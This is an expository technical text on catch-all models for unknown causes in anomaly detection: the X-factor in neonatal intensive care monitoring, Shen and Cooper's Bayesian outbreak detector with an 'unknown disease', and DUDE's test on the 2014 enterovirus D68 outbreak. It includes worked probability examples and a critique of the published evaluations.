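In an ordinary hidden Markov model, each state has a fixed distribution of readings. That suits a baby's heart rate badly, because it drifts: a stable baby may be at 155 beats a minute now and 170 an hour later. A linear dynamical system instead predicts each reading from the ones before it. It keeps a running estimate of the baby's true condition, $x_t$, and relates it to the probes' readings, $y_t$:

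$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + d + \text{noise}(Q), \qquad y_t = C x_t + \text{noise}(R)$$

$A$ and $d$ describe how the true values change from one second to the next, and $Q$ is the variance of their random changes. $C$ determines which of the true values the probes measure, and $R$ is the variance of the probes' errors. Every second, a calculation called a Kalman filter predicts the next reading, compares it with the actual one and corrects the estimate of the true values.

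A *switching* linear dynamical system has several sets of these parameters and a hidden switch that selects one. In the Edinburgh version, the switch consists of several on-off factors, and more than one can be on at once. Four factors give 16 combinations, and adding the X-factor doubles that to 32. The chance that a factor turns on or off comes from counting how often it did so in records that clinicians had annotated. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination, as in Smyth's monitor, but here the exact calculation grows exponentially with time, so the program approximates it.

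When staff take a blood sample, they divert blood from the line that contains the pressure sensor, and a saline pump pushes against the sensor. The recorded pressure then rises in a straight line, regardless of the baby's actual blood pressure. The model attributes this rise to the pump and carries forward its estimate of the baby's blood pressure, with growing uncertainty, until the real readings return.

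### Widening the normal model

The X-factor copies every parameter of the normal model except the variance of the true values' random movements, which it multiplies by a constant $\xi$ greater than 1:

$$Q_X = \xi\, Q_{\text{normal}}$$

The effect is easiest to see with one reading and no movement over time. Suppose a baby's normal heart rate follows a bell curve around 160 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 5. With $\xi = 50$, the X-factor is a bell curve around the same average with a standard deviation of about 35. Suppose also that bradycardia gives readings around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. (The real bradycardia model describes a smooth fall and recovery.) The likelihoods per beat a minute are then:

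| Reading | Normal | X-factor | Bradycardia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.080 | 0.011 | about 0 |
| 200 | about 0 | 0.006 | about 0 |
| 100 | about 0 | 0.003 | 0.040 |

At 160 the normal model fits best, since the X-factor has spread its probability more thinly. At 200 only the X-factor gives the reading an appreciable probability. At 100 the X-factor also does far better than the normal model, but bradycardia predicts the reading 15 times as well and wins it back. The normal and widened curves cross at $r$ standard deviations from the average, where

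$$\ln \xi = r^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\xi}\right)$$

For $\xi = 50$ the crossing is at two standard deviations, or 150 and 170 beats a minute.

Quinn points out that, for independent readings like these, the X-factor amounts to a threshold on the normal likelihood. The two differ when the signal moves over time. Quinn and Williams show in *Physiological Monitoring with Factorial Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* that inflating $Q$ raises the power of the underlying signal by the same factor at every frequency, so both slow drifts and quick flutters become larger. The filter also gives new readings more weight, because a larger $Q$ allows the true values to move further. Quinn compares this to tracking a plane by radar. While the plane holds its course, the tracker should rely on its prediction and discount a stray reading, but once the plane turns unexpectedly, the tracker should follow the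 radar.

Quinn also tried two other catch-alls. One modelled unusual data as white noise, in which every reading is independent of the last. This is more general than a widened normal model, but its responses were erratic because white noise is so unlike real heart rates. Quinn warns that the monitor may then attribute data to a known factor when they belong to the catch-all. The other inflated the probes' error variance $R$ instead of $Q$. It detected sudden breaks in the signal, such as faulty readings, but missed smoother changes. The comparison covers only two stretches of record, judged by eye, but it suggests that a catch-all for signals of this kind works better if it keeps some of their normal structure.

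### A multiplier of 100 or of 1.2

The idea of inflating the noise came from forecasting. According to Quinn and colleagues, Mike West and Jeff Harrison describe a similar extra state in their book *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* and suggest a multiplier of 100. Researchers used switching models in medicine before the X-factor was introduced. In 1983, Smith and West used one to look for changes in patients' creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, soon after a kidney transplant. This is the earliest case known to Stanculescu (*Dynamical Models for Neonatal Intensive Care Monitoring*, 2014).

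West and Harrison's extra state was for a sudden jump in level within a single time step, whereas the Edinburgh team wanted to detect disturbances lasting minutes. They settled on a multiplier of 1.2. To see why the two purposes need such different values, measure each prediction error in normal standard deviations and call it $z$. If the errors are independent, one error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\xi}}\exp\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{\xi}\right)\right)$$

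times as probable under the X-factor as under the normal model. For a single jump of six standard deviations, this ratio is about 18 with a multiplier of 1.2 and over five million with a multiplier of 100. Now suppose that the errors are typically only one and a half times their normal size, but stay that way for a minute. Over 60 readings, a multiplier of 1.2 favours the X-factor by a factor of more than 300. A multiplier of 100 favours "normal" overwhelmingly, because it predicts errors much larger than these.

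Because the multiplier is small, the two curves cross at about one standard deviation, so roughly three in ten normal readings fit the X-factor slightly better than the normal model. As with Smyth's antenna, the transition probabilities keep the monitor from reacting to each of them.

Quinn suggests starting the multiplier at 5 and letting the program re-estimate it from records in which nobody has marked the unexplained periods. The program estimates which seconds probably belong to the X-factor, then averages their squared prediction errors in units of the normal variance. It uses the result as the new multiplier and repeats the process. In one record with a blood sample and a 13-minute disturbance of blood pressure, the program with a multiplier of 5 missed much of the disturbance and raised false alarms on either side of the blood sample. Four rounds of re-estimation lowered the multiplier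 to 1.24 and reduced both kinds of error.

This gives the designer some evidence for the catch-all's spread, which Barnard thought nobody could have. But the evidence comes from past disturbances, and the next one may be different, so Quinn advises raising the multiplier if the training examples were unusually mild.

### Which factor overrides which

When several factors are active at once, the model needs a rule for which one produces each reading. For example, if the heart slows while its electrode is disconnected, the monitor receives only zeros, as it would with a healthy heart. Quinn and colleagues ranked the factors so that each overrides those below it on the channels it affects. Lost signals come first, followed by blood samples, a detached temperature probe, an open incubator, recalibration of a probe that measures gases through the skin, and bradycardia. The X-factor comes next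 and overrides only the normal model. With this ranking, the designers can also fit each factor separately, which requires less training data because they don't need examples of every combination.

The X-factor affects every physiological channel, so it could have gone at the top of the factor ordering or near the bottom. Near the bottom, it explains only what the known factors don't. If an electrode comes off during an unusual episode, the lost signal explains the heart rate reading, and the X-factor can still explain everything else. However, a known factor may hide a new problem. In one published record, staff open the incubator and the baby's heart rate spikes. The monitor attributes the spike to the handling, and the X-factor responds only to the disturbance that continues after the incubator appears to have been closed. That attribution may well be right, but a new illness that began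 during the handling would look the same on the heart rate and blood pressure channels.

The scheme can also fail if a known factor is wider than the normal model. Far from the average, the widest distribution gives the highest likelihood, so a very variable known factor would fit the strange readings better than the X-factor does. With a multiplier of 1.2, the X-factor's random movements have a standard deviation only about 10% larger than normal, so a known factor only slightly wider than normal could cause this problem. Quinn and colleagues advise checking for it by comparing the power of the different models at each frequency.

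Their own factor for handling nearly has this problem. Babies' readings vary more when somebody handles them, and the fitted model resembled the normal one with extra noise, as does the X-factor. The two remain distinct because opening the incubator lowers its humidity, and the handling factor predicts that drop. This difference depends on the equipment. For two of the fifteen babies in Quinn's main test, staff had changed the incubator's settings, and the resulting swings in humidity spoiled the detection of handling. Stanculescu had no humidity readings, and reports that newer incubators respond less to an open door.

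### Testing the X-factor on the ward's records

Quinn and Williams (2007), in *Known Unknowns*, tested the X-factor on 24-hour records from 13 babies, using four for training and nine for testing, with a multiplier of 2. The fuller study had 15 babies and 360 hours of data. It used a multiplier of 1.2, and tested each group of five babies with a model trained on the other ten. In both studies, the normal model for each baby came from half an hour of that baby's own stable data. The AUCs, calculated second by second, were:

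| Factor | 2007, without X-factor | 2007, with X-factor | Fuller study, without | Fuller study, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradycardia | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Blood sample | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Temperature probe off | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Handling or open incubator | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| X-factor | – | 0.81 | – | 0.69 |

Adding the catch-all therefore barely harmed detection of known causes. Most of the probability it gained came from "normal", the label the monitor had been assigning to periods when something was wrong. The studies used different multipliers and divided the data differently, so the fall from 0.81 to 0.69 does not show that 2 is the better multiplier.

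Both studies also ran the X-factor with no other factors, counting any annotated departure from normal as something it should detect. Its AUC was 0.73 in the first study and 0.72 in the second. When the researchers added the known factors, bradycardias and blood samples previously assigned to the X-factor were assigned to their own models, as in the one-dimensional example.

In the fuller study, clinical experts marked 605 episodes as "Abnormal (other)", meaning a clinically significant change that none of the known factors explained. These are the changes the X-factor is meant to detect. They lasted 32 hours in total, compared with 41 hours for open incubators and less than 18 for the other four annotated factors combined. A model limited to the known factors would have had no correct label for about 9% of the record.

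What counts as abnormal is partly a matter of opinion. Two experts, one of them McIntosh, first agreed on a policy using another baby's record, then marked these episodes independently. Quinn scored each expert's marks against the other's, as if they were a detector's output, and got an average AUC of 0.85. In one record, both experts marked a rise in blood pressure, but only one marked two brief drops in oxygen that followed. The study counted each second of data as abnormal if either expert had marked it. An AUC of 0.69 is less disappointing when compared with 0.85 instead of a perfect score of 1, though the gap is still large.

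When Quinn counted the X-factor as on whenever its probability exceeded 50%, it was on for 20.0% of the abnormal seconds and off for 95.9% of the rest. The abnormal seconds totalled 32 hours and the rest about 320, so the X-factor was on for a little over 6 hours of abnormal time and about 13 hours of other time. Roughly two-thirds of the time it flagged was therefore time that neither expert had marked as "Abnormal (other)", which does not support Quinn's conclusion that whatever it picks up is likely to matter to a doctor. Lowering the threshold to 10% raised the share of abnormal seconds caught to 33.6%, but more than doubled the false positives.

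Some of these errors are only in timing. Quinn repeated the evaluation with whole episodes, counting a detection as correct if it spanned the midpoint of an episode that the experts had marked. The X-factor's AUC rose to 0.94. This is encouraging, because it means that real detections mostly had higher scores than false ones. But the calculation includes only detections, so the AUC does not measure how many episodes the monitor would miss.

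The X-factor often starts late. In one record the baby's blood pressure rises, its oxygen drops steeply and its heart slows. The bradycardia factor comes on at about the right time, but the X-factor comes on later than the start marked by the experts. The experts had the whole record, whereas the monitor uses only past data, and the first seconds of a serious change can look like ordinary variation. The X-factor also tends to stay on after an episode has ended. Quinn and Williams show that recalculating the probabilities with later data corrects this, but an alarm has to sound before the whole record is available. Quinn suggests a short fixed wait as a compromise. None of these studies reports an average detection delay.

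### Taking patterns out of the X-factor

The X-factor often responded to desaturation, a drop in the oxygen carried by the blood, which every neonatal doctor knows. Desaturation was an unmodelled cause only because nobody had yet built a factor for it, and Quinn and colleagues recommended doing so. Adding that factor would also require a change to the model's structure, which treats factors as turning on and off independently. Bradycardia often follows desaturation because a lack of oxygen slows the heart. The X-factor also responded to the rise in blood pressure that often accompanies bradycardia, which doctors could already explain. The reported AUCs therefore measure the detection of a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar events, and provide little evidence of how well the model would detect an illness that nobody has seen before.

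A persistent X-factor might also mean that the baby has changed. Quinn suggests that if the factor's probability stays high for an hour or more, the monitor could treat the current readings as the "new normal" and retrain. He recognises that a monitor that retrained too readily would come to treat any disturbance as normal.

The X-factor is a widened copy of the normal model, so it depends on a good sample of normal data. In the original system, somebody had to choose that sample by hand for every baby. Williams and Stanculescu (2011), in *Automating the Calibration of a Neonatal Condition Monitoring System*, trained a classifier to choose it instead, with little loss of accuracy. When they deliberately calibrated the monitor on badly corrupted data, the AUC for bradycardia fell from 0.89 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. They used the experts' X-factor annotations to identify abnormal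 intervals. They tested the monitor only on the four known factors, but a corrupted sample would presumably harm the X-factor too.

Stanculescu later studied whether such events could give early warning of sepsis, a dangerous infection of the bloodstream. He used 36 recordings of 30 hours each from 24 babies. Half of the recordings were from around the time of a blood test that confirmed sepsis. Clinicians now marked desaturation as a separate category, with 742 episodes in the sepsis recordings and 231 in the others. They assigned anything left over to an X-factor category. Stanculescu and his collaborators searched this category for recurring patterns and found small dips in heart rate, too shallow to count as bradycardia, that became more frequent in the nine hours before the positive test. They named these "mini-bradycardias", defined them as drops of 15 to 30 beats a minute, and annotated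 them separately, marking 598 in the sepsis recordings and 374 in the others.

Smyth had hoped a program would do something close to this with the contents of his unknown state, but here people found the pattern by inspecting episodes that other people had marked. About 17 of the 1,080 hours remained in the X-factor category, a much smaller share than the 9% in the earlier study, though the babies, channels and definitions had all changed. Stanculescu did not use the remainder to infer sepsis, because an X-factor episode can come from either the baby or the equipment.

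## Simulated disease outbreaks: what an "unknown disease" adds and costs

Researchers can use simulated disease outbreaks to measure how much sooner a catch-all raises the alarm and how much it delays the detection of known causes, neither of which was measured in the antenna tests or the ward records. This is possible because they choose the disease and when the outbreak starts, and can test monitors with and without a catch-all on the same outbreak. Yanna Shen and Gregory Cooper of the University of Pittsburgh published several such experiments between 2007 and 2012.

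### A monitor for anthrax alone

Cooper had earlier helped build PANDA, a monitor that looks for a single known cause, an outdoor release of anthrax spores. *Bayesian Biosurveillance of Disease Outbreaks*, by Cooper, Dash and colleagues, describes it as a Bayesian network of about 20 million variables, covering 1.4 million people around Pittsburgh. Each person has 14 variables, including age, home zip code and any recent visit to an emergency department with respiratory symptoms. People with identical data share one calculation, and a new arrival at a hospital changes only that person's contribution to the total. PANDA could therefore process an hour's arrivals, about 26 patients, in 11 seconds.

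The team added simulated anthrax cases to real patient records from 2002. With the alarm threshold high enough to prevent all false alarms, PANDA took about 46 hours on average to detect the largest release and about 132 hours for one an eighth that size. The simulator produced no patients in the first 24 hours, to allow for incubation. A version that also modelled which way the spores drifted was up to 9.6 hours faster.

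A detailed model of a known cause can therefore save hours. But PANDA could attribute a surge of respiratory patients only to anthrax or ordinary illness, not to a new virus.

### The hybrid model

Shen and Cooper wanted a monitor "to detect known causes of anomalies well and to detect unknown causes at all". Their Bayesian hybrid algorithm combines models of known diseases with one catch-all, the "unknown disease". Its daily input is one yes-or-no symptom, such as a cough, for every patient who came to an emergency department in the past 24 hours.

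The model starts with whether there is an outbreak. If there is, it is an outbreak of exactly one disease, either a known one or the unknown one. Some fraction $f$ of the population then comes to hospital with that disease. If $v$ is the usual chance that a person comes in with an ordinary complaint, each person is in one of three situations:

| Situation | Probability |
|---|---|
| In hospital with the outbreak disease | $f$ |
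| In hospital with an ordinary complaint | $(1-f)\,v$ |
| Not in hospital | $(1-f)(1-v)$ |

Finally, each patient has the symptom with a probability that depends on the patient's disease. These probabilities are uncertain, so each has a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that can be sharply peaked or completely flat. For ordinary complaints, Shen and Cooper estimated the curve from a year of emergency reports in Pittsburgh. For each known outbreak disease, an infectious disease specialist gave the rate he expected and a range he was 90% sure contained it, and Shen and Cooper looked for a curve that matched both.

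The known disease in the earlier cough example had a fixed cough rate of 0.8. If a specialist expected a rate of 80% and was 90% sure that it lay between about 70% and 89%, the curve Beta(40, 10) would describe that belief. Averaging over this curve raises the probability of 11 coughs in 20 patients from 0.0074 to 0.016, so including uncertainty about the rate already makes unusual data more probable under the known disease. The unknown disease has the flat curve Beta(1, 1), which again gives a probability of 1/21, or 0.048.

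In the cough example, however, all 20 patients had the same cause. In an outbreak, the people with the new disease arrive mixed with other patients. Suppose that 130 ordinary patients, 30% of whom cough, are joined by 20 with a new disease. About 39 of the ordinary patients and between 0 and 20 of the new ones will cough, so the expected cough rate in the whole group is between 26% and 39%, however strange the new disease is. The model also includes the people who stayed at home, so the arrival of 20 extra patients is itself evidence.

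The unknown disease is vague only about symptoms. It has the same distribution for $f$ as the known diseases, and every value of $f$ means extra patients, so it would not fit an illness that killed people before they reached a hospital.

The monitor's output is a likelihood ratio:

$$LR=\frac{\sum_k P(\text{data}\mid\text{disease}_k)\,P(\text{disease}_k\mid\text{outbreak})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{no outbreak})}$$

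This spares the designer from stating how probable an outbreak is. That prior would change the size of the posterior but not which days look most suspicious. The designer still has to divide the outbreak probability among the diseases, and Shen and Cooper divided it equally. With one known disease, the unknown disease got half of that probability, compared with a fifth in the cough example.

### The two-by-two experiment

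For the background, Shen and Cooper used the daily number of emergency patients at a large hospital near Pittsburgh in 2005, about 130, but simulated the patients' symptoms. For each day, the program drew a symptom rate from the curve for ordinary complaints, then drew the number of patients with the symptom.

They then added outbreaks of three diseases: cryptosporidiosis (an intestinal infection), early-stage anthrax and inhalation tularemia. The number of new cases per day rose in a straight line for the first half of the outbreak and stayed level for the second half. They used three levels of severity and three symptoms (cough, headache and abdominal pain), one symptom at a time, and started the outbreaks on eight random dates in each of 12 months. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 96 = 2,592 datasets.

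Each outbreak went past four versions of the monitor. In two of them, the known disease on the list was the one causing the outbreak. In the other two it was a different disease, so the real cause was unmodelled. One version of each pair had the unknown disease and the other did not. Shen and Cooper set every version's threshold to give one false alarm a month on the 2005 background, then averaged the detection delays:

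| | Without the unknown disease | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak disease modelled | 6.05 days | 6.18 days | 3 hours slower |
| Outbreak disease not modelled | 7.14 days | 6.38 days | 18 hours faster |

The monitor with only the wrong disease on its list still detected the outbreak, about a day later than one with the right disease. Extra patients are a sign of any outbreak, so even a wrong disease may fit the data better than no outbreak. The catch-all cut the delay by about 70%.

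### When the catch-all pays

Let $q$ be the share of outbreaks that come from unmodelled diseases. The catch-all shortens the average delay if

$$(1-q)\times 6.18+q\times 6.38<(1-q)\times 6.05+q\times 7.14$$

which simplifies to $0.13\,(1-q)<0.76\,q$. The two sides are equal at $q=0.13/0.89$, or 14.6% with these rounded delays; Shen and Cooper give 14%. If more than about one outbreak in seven comes from a disease that is not on the list, the catch-all is worth having.

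Shen and Cooper do not estimate the real share. They think it plausibly exceeds the break-even point in some settings, such as the Olympic Games, where a terrorist might choose a new infectious agent. The share also depends on how many diseases the designer has listed.

The calculation treats an hour's delay as equally harmful for every disease. If an hour lost to a new disease did twice the harm of an hour lost to a known one, the break-even would fall to about 8%. The 14% figure was also calculated for a catch-all with half the outbreak weight. A smaller weight would presumably reduce both the delay in detecting known diseases and the time saved in detecting new ones, so the break-even could rise or fall.

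### How the simulation shaped the result

The "new" diseases in this experiment were familiar ones that the experimenters had left off the list. Two years earlier, in *A Bayesian Biosurveillance Method that Models Unknown Outbreak Diseases*, Shen and Cooper had found that the benefit of the catch-all depends on how much the new disease differs from the known ones. They built their catch-all, which they called a "safety net", from the gaps between the known diseases' cough rates. They simulated single days with ten outbreak patients and about 90 others, and tried all 56 ordered pairs of eight diseases, with one causing the outbreak and the other on the monitor's list.

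When smallpox caused the outbreak and the monitor modeled only late-stage plague, whose victims cough far more, adding the safety net made the likelihood ratio 6.7 times as large on average. When influenza caused the outbreak and the monitor modeled only asthma, the safety net reduced the ratio by about a fifth. On average, the safety net increased the ratio in 33 of the 56 disease pairs. When the monitor modeled the right disease, the safety net lowered the ratio by a factor of 1.14 to 1.34. The known disease keeps half of the outbreak weight, so the safety net can at most halve the ratio, while the possible increase has no such limit. These figures don't account for false alarms, which the safety net may also affect because it changes the ratio on days without an outbreak.

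In the 2009 experiment, each monitor had only one known disease on its list, although Shen and Cooper had models for ten. A monitor that used all ten would more often include a disease resembling the new one, so the catch-all would add less. The 18 hours may therefore overstate its benefit.

Another simplification favoured the monitor without the catch-all. When the outbreak disease was on the list, the simulator drew its symptom rate from the same curve the monitor used, so the monitor's model of that disease was exactly right. A real anthrax outbreak might differ from what the specialist expected, in which case a catch-all could help detect even a known disease.

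The background data were also unrealistically easy to model. The patient numbers were real, but the ordinary symptoms were generated from the same model that the monitor used for them. Real symptom rates vary with the seasons, and a bad week for colds could look like an unknown disease. Keeping to one false alarm a month would then require a higher threshold, which would delay detection. All 2,592 datasets use the same year of patient numbers from one hospital.

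Two outbreaks also could not happen at once, as when a new virus arrives during the influenza season. Shen and Cooper conjecture that the unknown disease would still help, because a flat distribution can match many patterns, but they did not test this.

The alarm depends on the combined likelihood ratio of the known and unknown diseases, so the detection delays do not show which of the two the monitor would have identified. On Smyth's antenna, the unknown state helped mainly by correcting the diagnosis. In an outbreak, a doctor would want to know whether to treat patients for anthrax or look for something new, but the experiment gives no figures on that.

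### Three symptoms at once

In *Multivariate Bayesian modeling of known and unknown causes of events*, Shen and Cooper (2012) extended the monitor to use cough, headache and abdominal pain together. They gave the unknown disease a separate flat distribution for each symptom's rate, so every combination of rates is equally likely. The exact calculation would have grown exponentially, so the program approximated it by drawing random sets of rates and averaging the results.

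The catch-all's vagueness is a greater disadvantage with three symptoms than with one. In the cough example, a model with the illness's true rate gave 11 coughs in 20 a probability about 3.7 times as high as the flat catch-all did. If three symptoms each had such a count, these ratios would multiply to about 50. But the poor fit of a wrong disease also multiplies across symptoms, which helps the catch-all.

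The experiment had the same two-by-two design and the same diseases, severities and dates. With all three symptoms in each dataset, there were 864 datasets. The delays at one false alarm a month were:

| | Without the unknown disease | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak disease modelled | 3.06 days | 3.25 days | 5 hours slower |
| Outbreak disease not modelled | 4.91 days | 3.55 days | 33 hours faster |

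Using three symptoms halved the detection delay for a modelled disease. It also made having the right model more important, since having the wrong disease on the list now delayed detection by almost two days. The catch-all removed nearly three-quarters of that added delay. In 2009 Shen and Cooper wrote that the catch-all did not significantly slow the detection of a modelled disease. With three symptoms, the slowdown was small but statistically significant (p = 0.03). The faster detection of an unmodelled disease was also statistically significant (p = 0.01).

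The break-even was estimated at 12%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so two standard errors either way give a range of zero to about 32%. A hospital that expected one outbreak in five to be new could not be confident from these simulations that the catch-all would shorten its average delay. There is much stronger evidence that the catch-all helps when the disease is unmodelled.

The monitor treats symptoms as independent once the patient's disease is known, so among patients with the same illness, those with a cough are no more likely to have a headache. Because Shen and Cooper simulated the patients on the same assumption, the experiment could not reveal any errors the assumption causes. They used simulated data because the hospitals they worked with did not yet record most findings electronically, and the starting date of a real outbreak is seldom known precisely. Cooper's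 group later tried a detector for unmodelled diseases on historical patient records (Aronis, Ferraro and colleagues, 2020, *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled*).

### Partly known diseases

The semi-informative priors in Shen's thesis are meant for diseases that are less well understood than influenza, for which a specialist can supply symptom rates, but not completely unknown.

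One such prior is a mixture. It combines the curves of one or more known diseases with a flat curve, in case the resemblance fails. Suppose that an influenza-like disease gets half its weight from the curve Beta(40, 10) and half from the flat one. The probabilities of two possible results among 20 patients are then:

| Coughs in 20 patients | Known disease | Flat catch-all | Half-and-half mixture |
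|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.048 | 0.116 |
| 11 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.032 |

The mixture's likelihood is more than twice that of the flat catch-all if the new disease resembles the known one, and about two-thirds of it if not. It can never be less than half. Shen and Cooper report that their simulations supported the mixture for partly known diseases, but their 2012 article does not report its detection delays.

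Another option is to specify only the direction of the change. Shen and Cooper (2010), in *A New Prior for Bayesian Anomaly Detection*, counted patients with respiratory complaints and assumed that an outbreak could only increase their share of the population. If the normal share is $\theta$, they treated the share during an outbreak as equally likely to be anywhere from $\theta$ to 1. The monitor estimates $\theta$ from the same weekday in previous weeks, excluding the latest two in case an outbreak has already begun.

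They compared this monitor with a control chart, a standard predictive check that measures how many standard deviations the day's count is above its usual average. The background this time was real respiratory complaints from 2002, in an area of about 400,000 people, and the outbreaks were 96 simulated anthrax releases. The table gives the hours by which the Bayesian monitor was faster:

| Weeks of past data | At no false alarms | At one false alarm a month |
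|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 22 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Only the gains with ten weeks or less of past data are statistically significant. Two weeks of data contain only two Mondays to estimate a normal Monday from, and Shen and Cooper cite advice that a control chart needs at least 20 past values. Only the 22-week comparison meets that condition, and in it the two methods were about equal. At two or more false alarms a month, they performed equally well with any amount of past data. The Bayesian monitor is therefore faster mainly when there is little past data.

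Shen and Cooper also point out that their monitor gives the probability of an outbreak, which health officials can weigh against the cost of an investigation, whereas a control chart gives a number of standard deviations. They cite estimates that detecting an anthrax outbreak an hour earlier could save up to $200 million.

But that probability depends heavily on the upper limit of the flat distribution. A limit of 1 allows the entire population to arrive at the emergency department in one day. Suppose that a normal day brings 100 respiratory patients, with a standard deviation of 15, and that today brings 165. With Shen and Cooper's 1% prior, the posterior probability of an outbreak is only about 1%, although the count is more than four standard deviations above average. If the designer instead assumed that at most 1% of the population could arrive in a day, the flat distribution would be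 about 100 times as dense and the posterior would be about 54%.

The ranking of days would stay the same, so the difference cannot show up in a comparison at a fixed false-alarm rate, but an official deciding whether to investigate would notice it at once. Smyth faced the same choice when he bounded his motor-current signal at 1 volt. A designer here could also look for a physical limit, such as the number of patients the hospitals can register in a day.

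## The 2014 enterovirus outbreak and New York's emergency departments: tests on real records

Testing a catch-all on real hospital records requires an outbreak of a disease that the monitor has no model for, and few records contain one. In the summer of 2014, a little-known virus, enterovirus D68, began sending unusually large numbers of American children to hospital. Cooper's group in Pittsburgh later used that outbreak to test two successors to the hybrid algorithm. Researchers in Pittsburgh and New York also built a system that has no disease models and instead learns new categories of illness from the words nurses type when patients arrive.

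### An outbreak of a known but unmodelled virus

Researchers first isolated enterovirus D68 in California in 1962, but before 2014 it had caused only scattered cases and small clusters. Midgley, Watson and colleagues, in *Severe respiratory illness associated with a nationwide outbreak of enterovirus D68*, count 120 reports of it to a voluntary US register between 1987 and 2013. Most hospital tests could not distinguish it from the rhinoviruses that cause colds, and doctors were not required to report it. Although specialists knew about the virus, nobody had built a model of it for a monitor to use.

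On 19 August 2014 a children's hospital in Kansas City told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that more children than usual were arriving with severe breathing trouble. Hospitals in Chicago and Colorado sent similar reports on 23 and 29 August. Midgley, Jackson and colleagues (2014) reported in *Severe Respiratory Illness Associated with Enterovirus D68* that the CDC's laboratory had found enterovirus D68 in 19 of 22 samples from Kansas City and 11 of 14 from Chicago. By mid-January 2015 the CDC had confirmed 1,153 cases in 49 states, according to *Epidemiology of Enterovirus D68 in Ontario*. The true number was much higher, because laboratories mainly tested severely ill patients.

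Among 614 hospital patients with the virus, 84% were short of breath and 70% wheezed, but only 48% had a fever. Because none of these symptoms is unusual, a monitor would have to detect the outbreak from how often they occurred or from the number of patients.

### DUDE: a uniform rate for every finding

Aronis and colleagues built a monitor called DUDE (Detection of Unmodeled Diseases from Evidence) and ran it on five years of emergency department reports from Salt Lake County, Utah. Software reads each report and records which of 65 findings the patient had, such as wheezing, headache or vomiting. DUDE then keeps only the patients who tested negative for all four of these respiratory viruses: influenza, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), parainfluenza and human metapneumovirus. These patients have either a new disease or the usual mixture of unexplained illnesses, which Aronis and colleagues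 call background illness.

For each finding, DUDE estimates a background rate from patients seen between 1 June and six weeks before the current day. It compares this rate with the findings in patients from the last four weeks. It leaves out the two weeks in between so that the first cases of a new disease are less likely to contaminate the background.

Suppose that the last four weeks brought $N$ patients, that $k$ of them had a certain finding, and that the background rate of this finding is $\theta$. If nobody has a new disease, the probability of $k$ is the binomial probability $\text{Bin}(k; N, \theta)$, as in the earlier cough example. Now suppose that $u$ of the patients have a new disease in which the finding occurs at rate $\phi$. If $i$ of the patients with the finding have background illness, the other $k-i$ must have the new disease, so the probability of $k$ is a sum over every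 possible split:

$$\sum_i \text{Bin}(i; N-u, \theta)\,\text{Bin}(k-i; u, \phi)$$

Nobody knows $\phi$, so DUDE treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over those values, every count from 0 to $u$ has the same probability, $1/(u+1)$, just as every cough count among 20 patients had a probability of 1/21. The sum therefore simplifies to

$$P(k \mid u) = \frac{1}{u+1}\sum_{i=\max(0,\,k-u)}^{\min(k,\,N-u)} \text{Bin}(i; N-u, \theta)$$

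The lower limit is there because at most $u$ patients can have the finding as a result of the new disease. (The published formula starts the sum at zero, which would count impossible splits.)

DUDE assumes that findings are independent once the patient's disease is known, so it multiplies these probabilities over all 65 findings. It does not know $u$ either, and treats every number from 1 to $N$ as equally likely. The Bayes factor in favour of a new disease is then

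$$\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\prod_f P(k_f \mid u)}{\prod_f \text{Bin}(k_f; N, \theta_f)}$$

With the 11 coughs among 20 patients and a background rate of 0.3, a single finding gives:

| Patients with the new disease | Probability of 11 coughs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 0.048 |

The average over 1 to 20 patients is 0.058, so the Bayes factor is 4.8. This is slightly higher than the factor of four for a catch-all that assigned the new illness to everyone, because the mixture allows for some ordinary patients. If only six patients had coughed, as the background rate predicts, the factor would have been 0.53, mild evidence against a new disease.

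On the real records, the Bayes factor rose slowly from the start of September 2014, passed 1 on 14 September and then climbed steeply. Wheezing, chest wall retractions (the skin pulling in between the ribs), runny nose and rapid breathing were among the findings that had become more common, which fit enterovirus D68. However, doctors in Salt Lake City already suspected the virus, as the spokeswoman for Primary Children's Hospital told reporters on 8 September (KSL, *Uncommon respiratory illness may be in Utah*). Federal tests confirmed it in 12 of 22 samples on 23 September, according to the Utah Department of Health's *Health Officials to Brief Media on State's First Confirmed Cases of Enterovirus* (2014). DUDE's Bayes factor therefore passed 1 six days after the hospital's statement and nine days before the confirmation.

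Aronis and colleagues call the ratio "odds" and interpret a value above 1 as meaning that a new disease is more likely than not. That is true only if the prior probability of a new disease was 50%. With a prior of 1%, the ratio, which is a Bayes factor, would have to exceed 99. In September 2014 a Utah official who had heard about the outbreak in Kansas City could reasonably have started with a prior well above 1%. The ratio also climbed steeply, so a stricter threshold would probably have delayed detection only briefly.

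The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because a child who wheezes is also more likely to have chest wall retractions and rapid breathing. If the monitor in the cough example also recorded a second finding that always accompanied the cough, that finding would add no information, but the formula would raise the Bayes factor from 4.8 to about 26. With 65 overlapping findings, a modest real difference can produce enormous odds. It is therefore safer to treat DUDE's output as a score and set the threshold based on how often it raises false alarms.

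DUDE also doesn't account for how many patients arrive. Its formula takes $N$ as given, so twice as many patients with the usual mixture of findings would look normal. Shen and Cooper's simulated monitor had used extra patients as evidence, and doctors in Utah noticed the number of patients. Andrew Pavia, chief of infectious diseases at the children's hospital, said in KUER's *Health Officials* (2014) that in twenty years he had never seen so many September hospitalisations for a viral disease.

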